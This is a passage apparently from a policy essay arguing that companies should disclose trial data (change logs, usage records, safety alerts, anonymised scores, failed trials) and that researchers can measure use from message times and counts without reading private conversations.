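For that, companies would have to share a dated list of changes to the product, records of how long each participant used it, and safety alerts. They should also release anonymised scores for everyone in the trial and the results of any earlier trials that failed. The Lumosity order already requires that company to keep the data behind its human trials available for the FTC to inspect.

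Researchers rarely need users' conversations, which may be very private. Message times and counts are enough to measure use, and many people will share them if asked. In the follow-up survey by Zhao and colleagues, 326 of 442 people agreed to share theirs.
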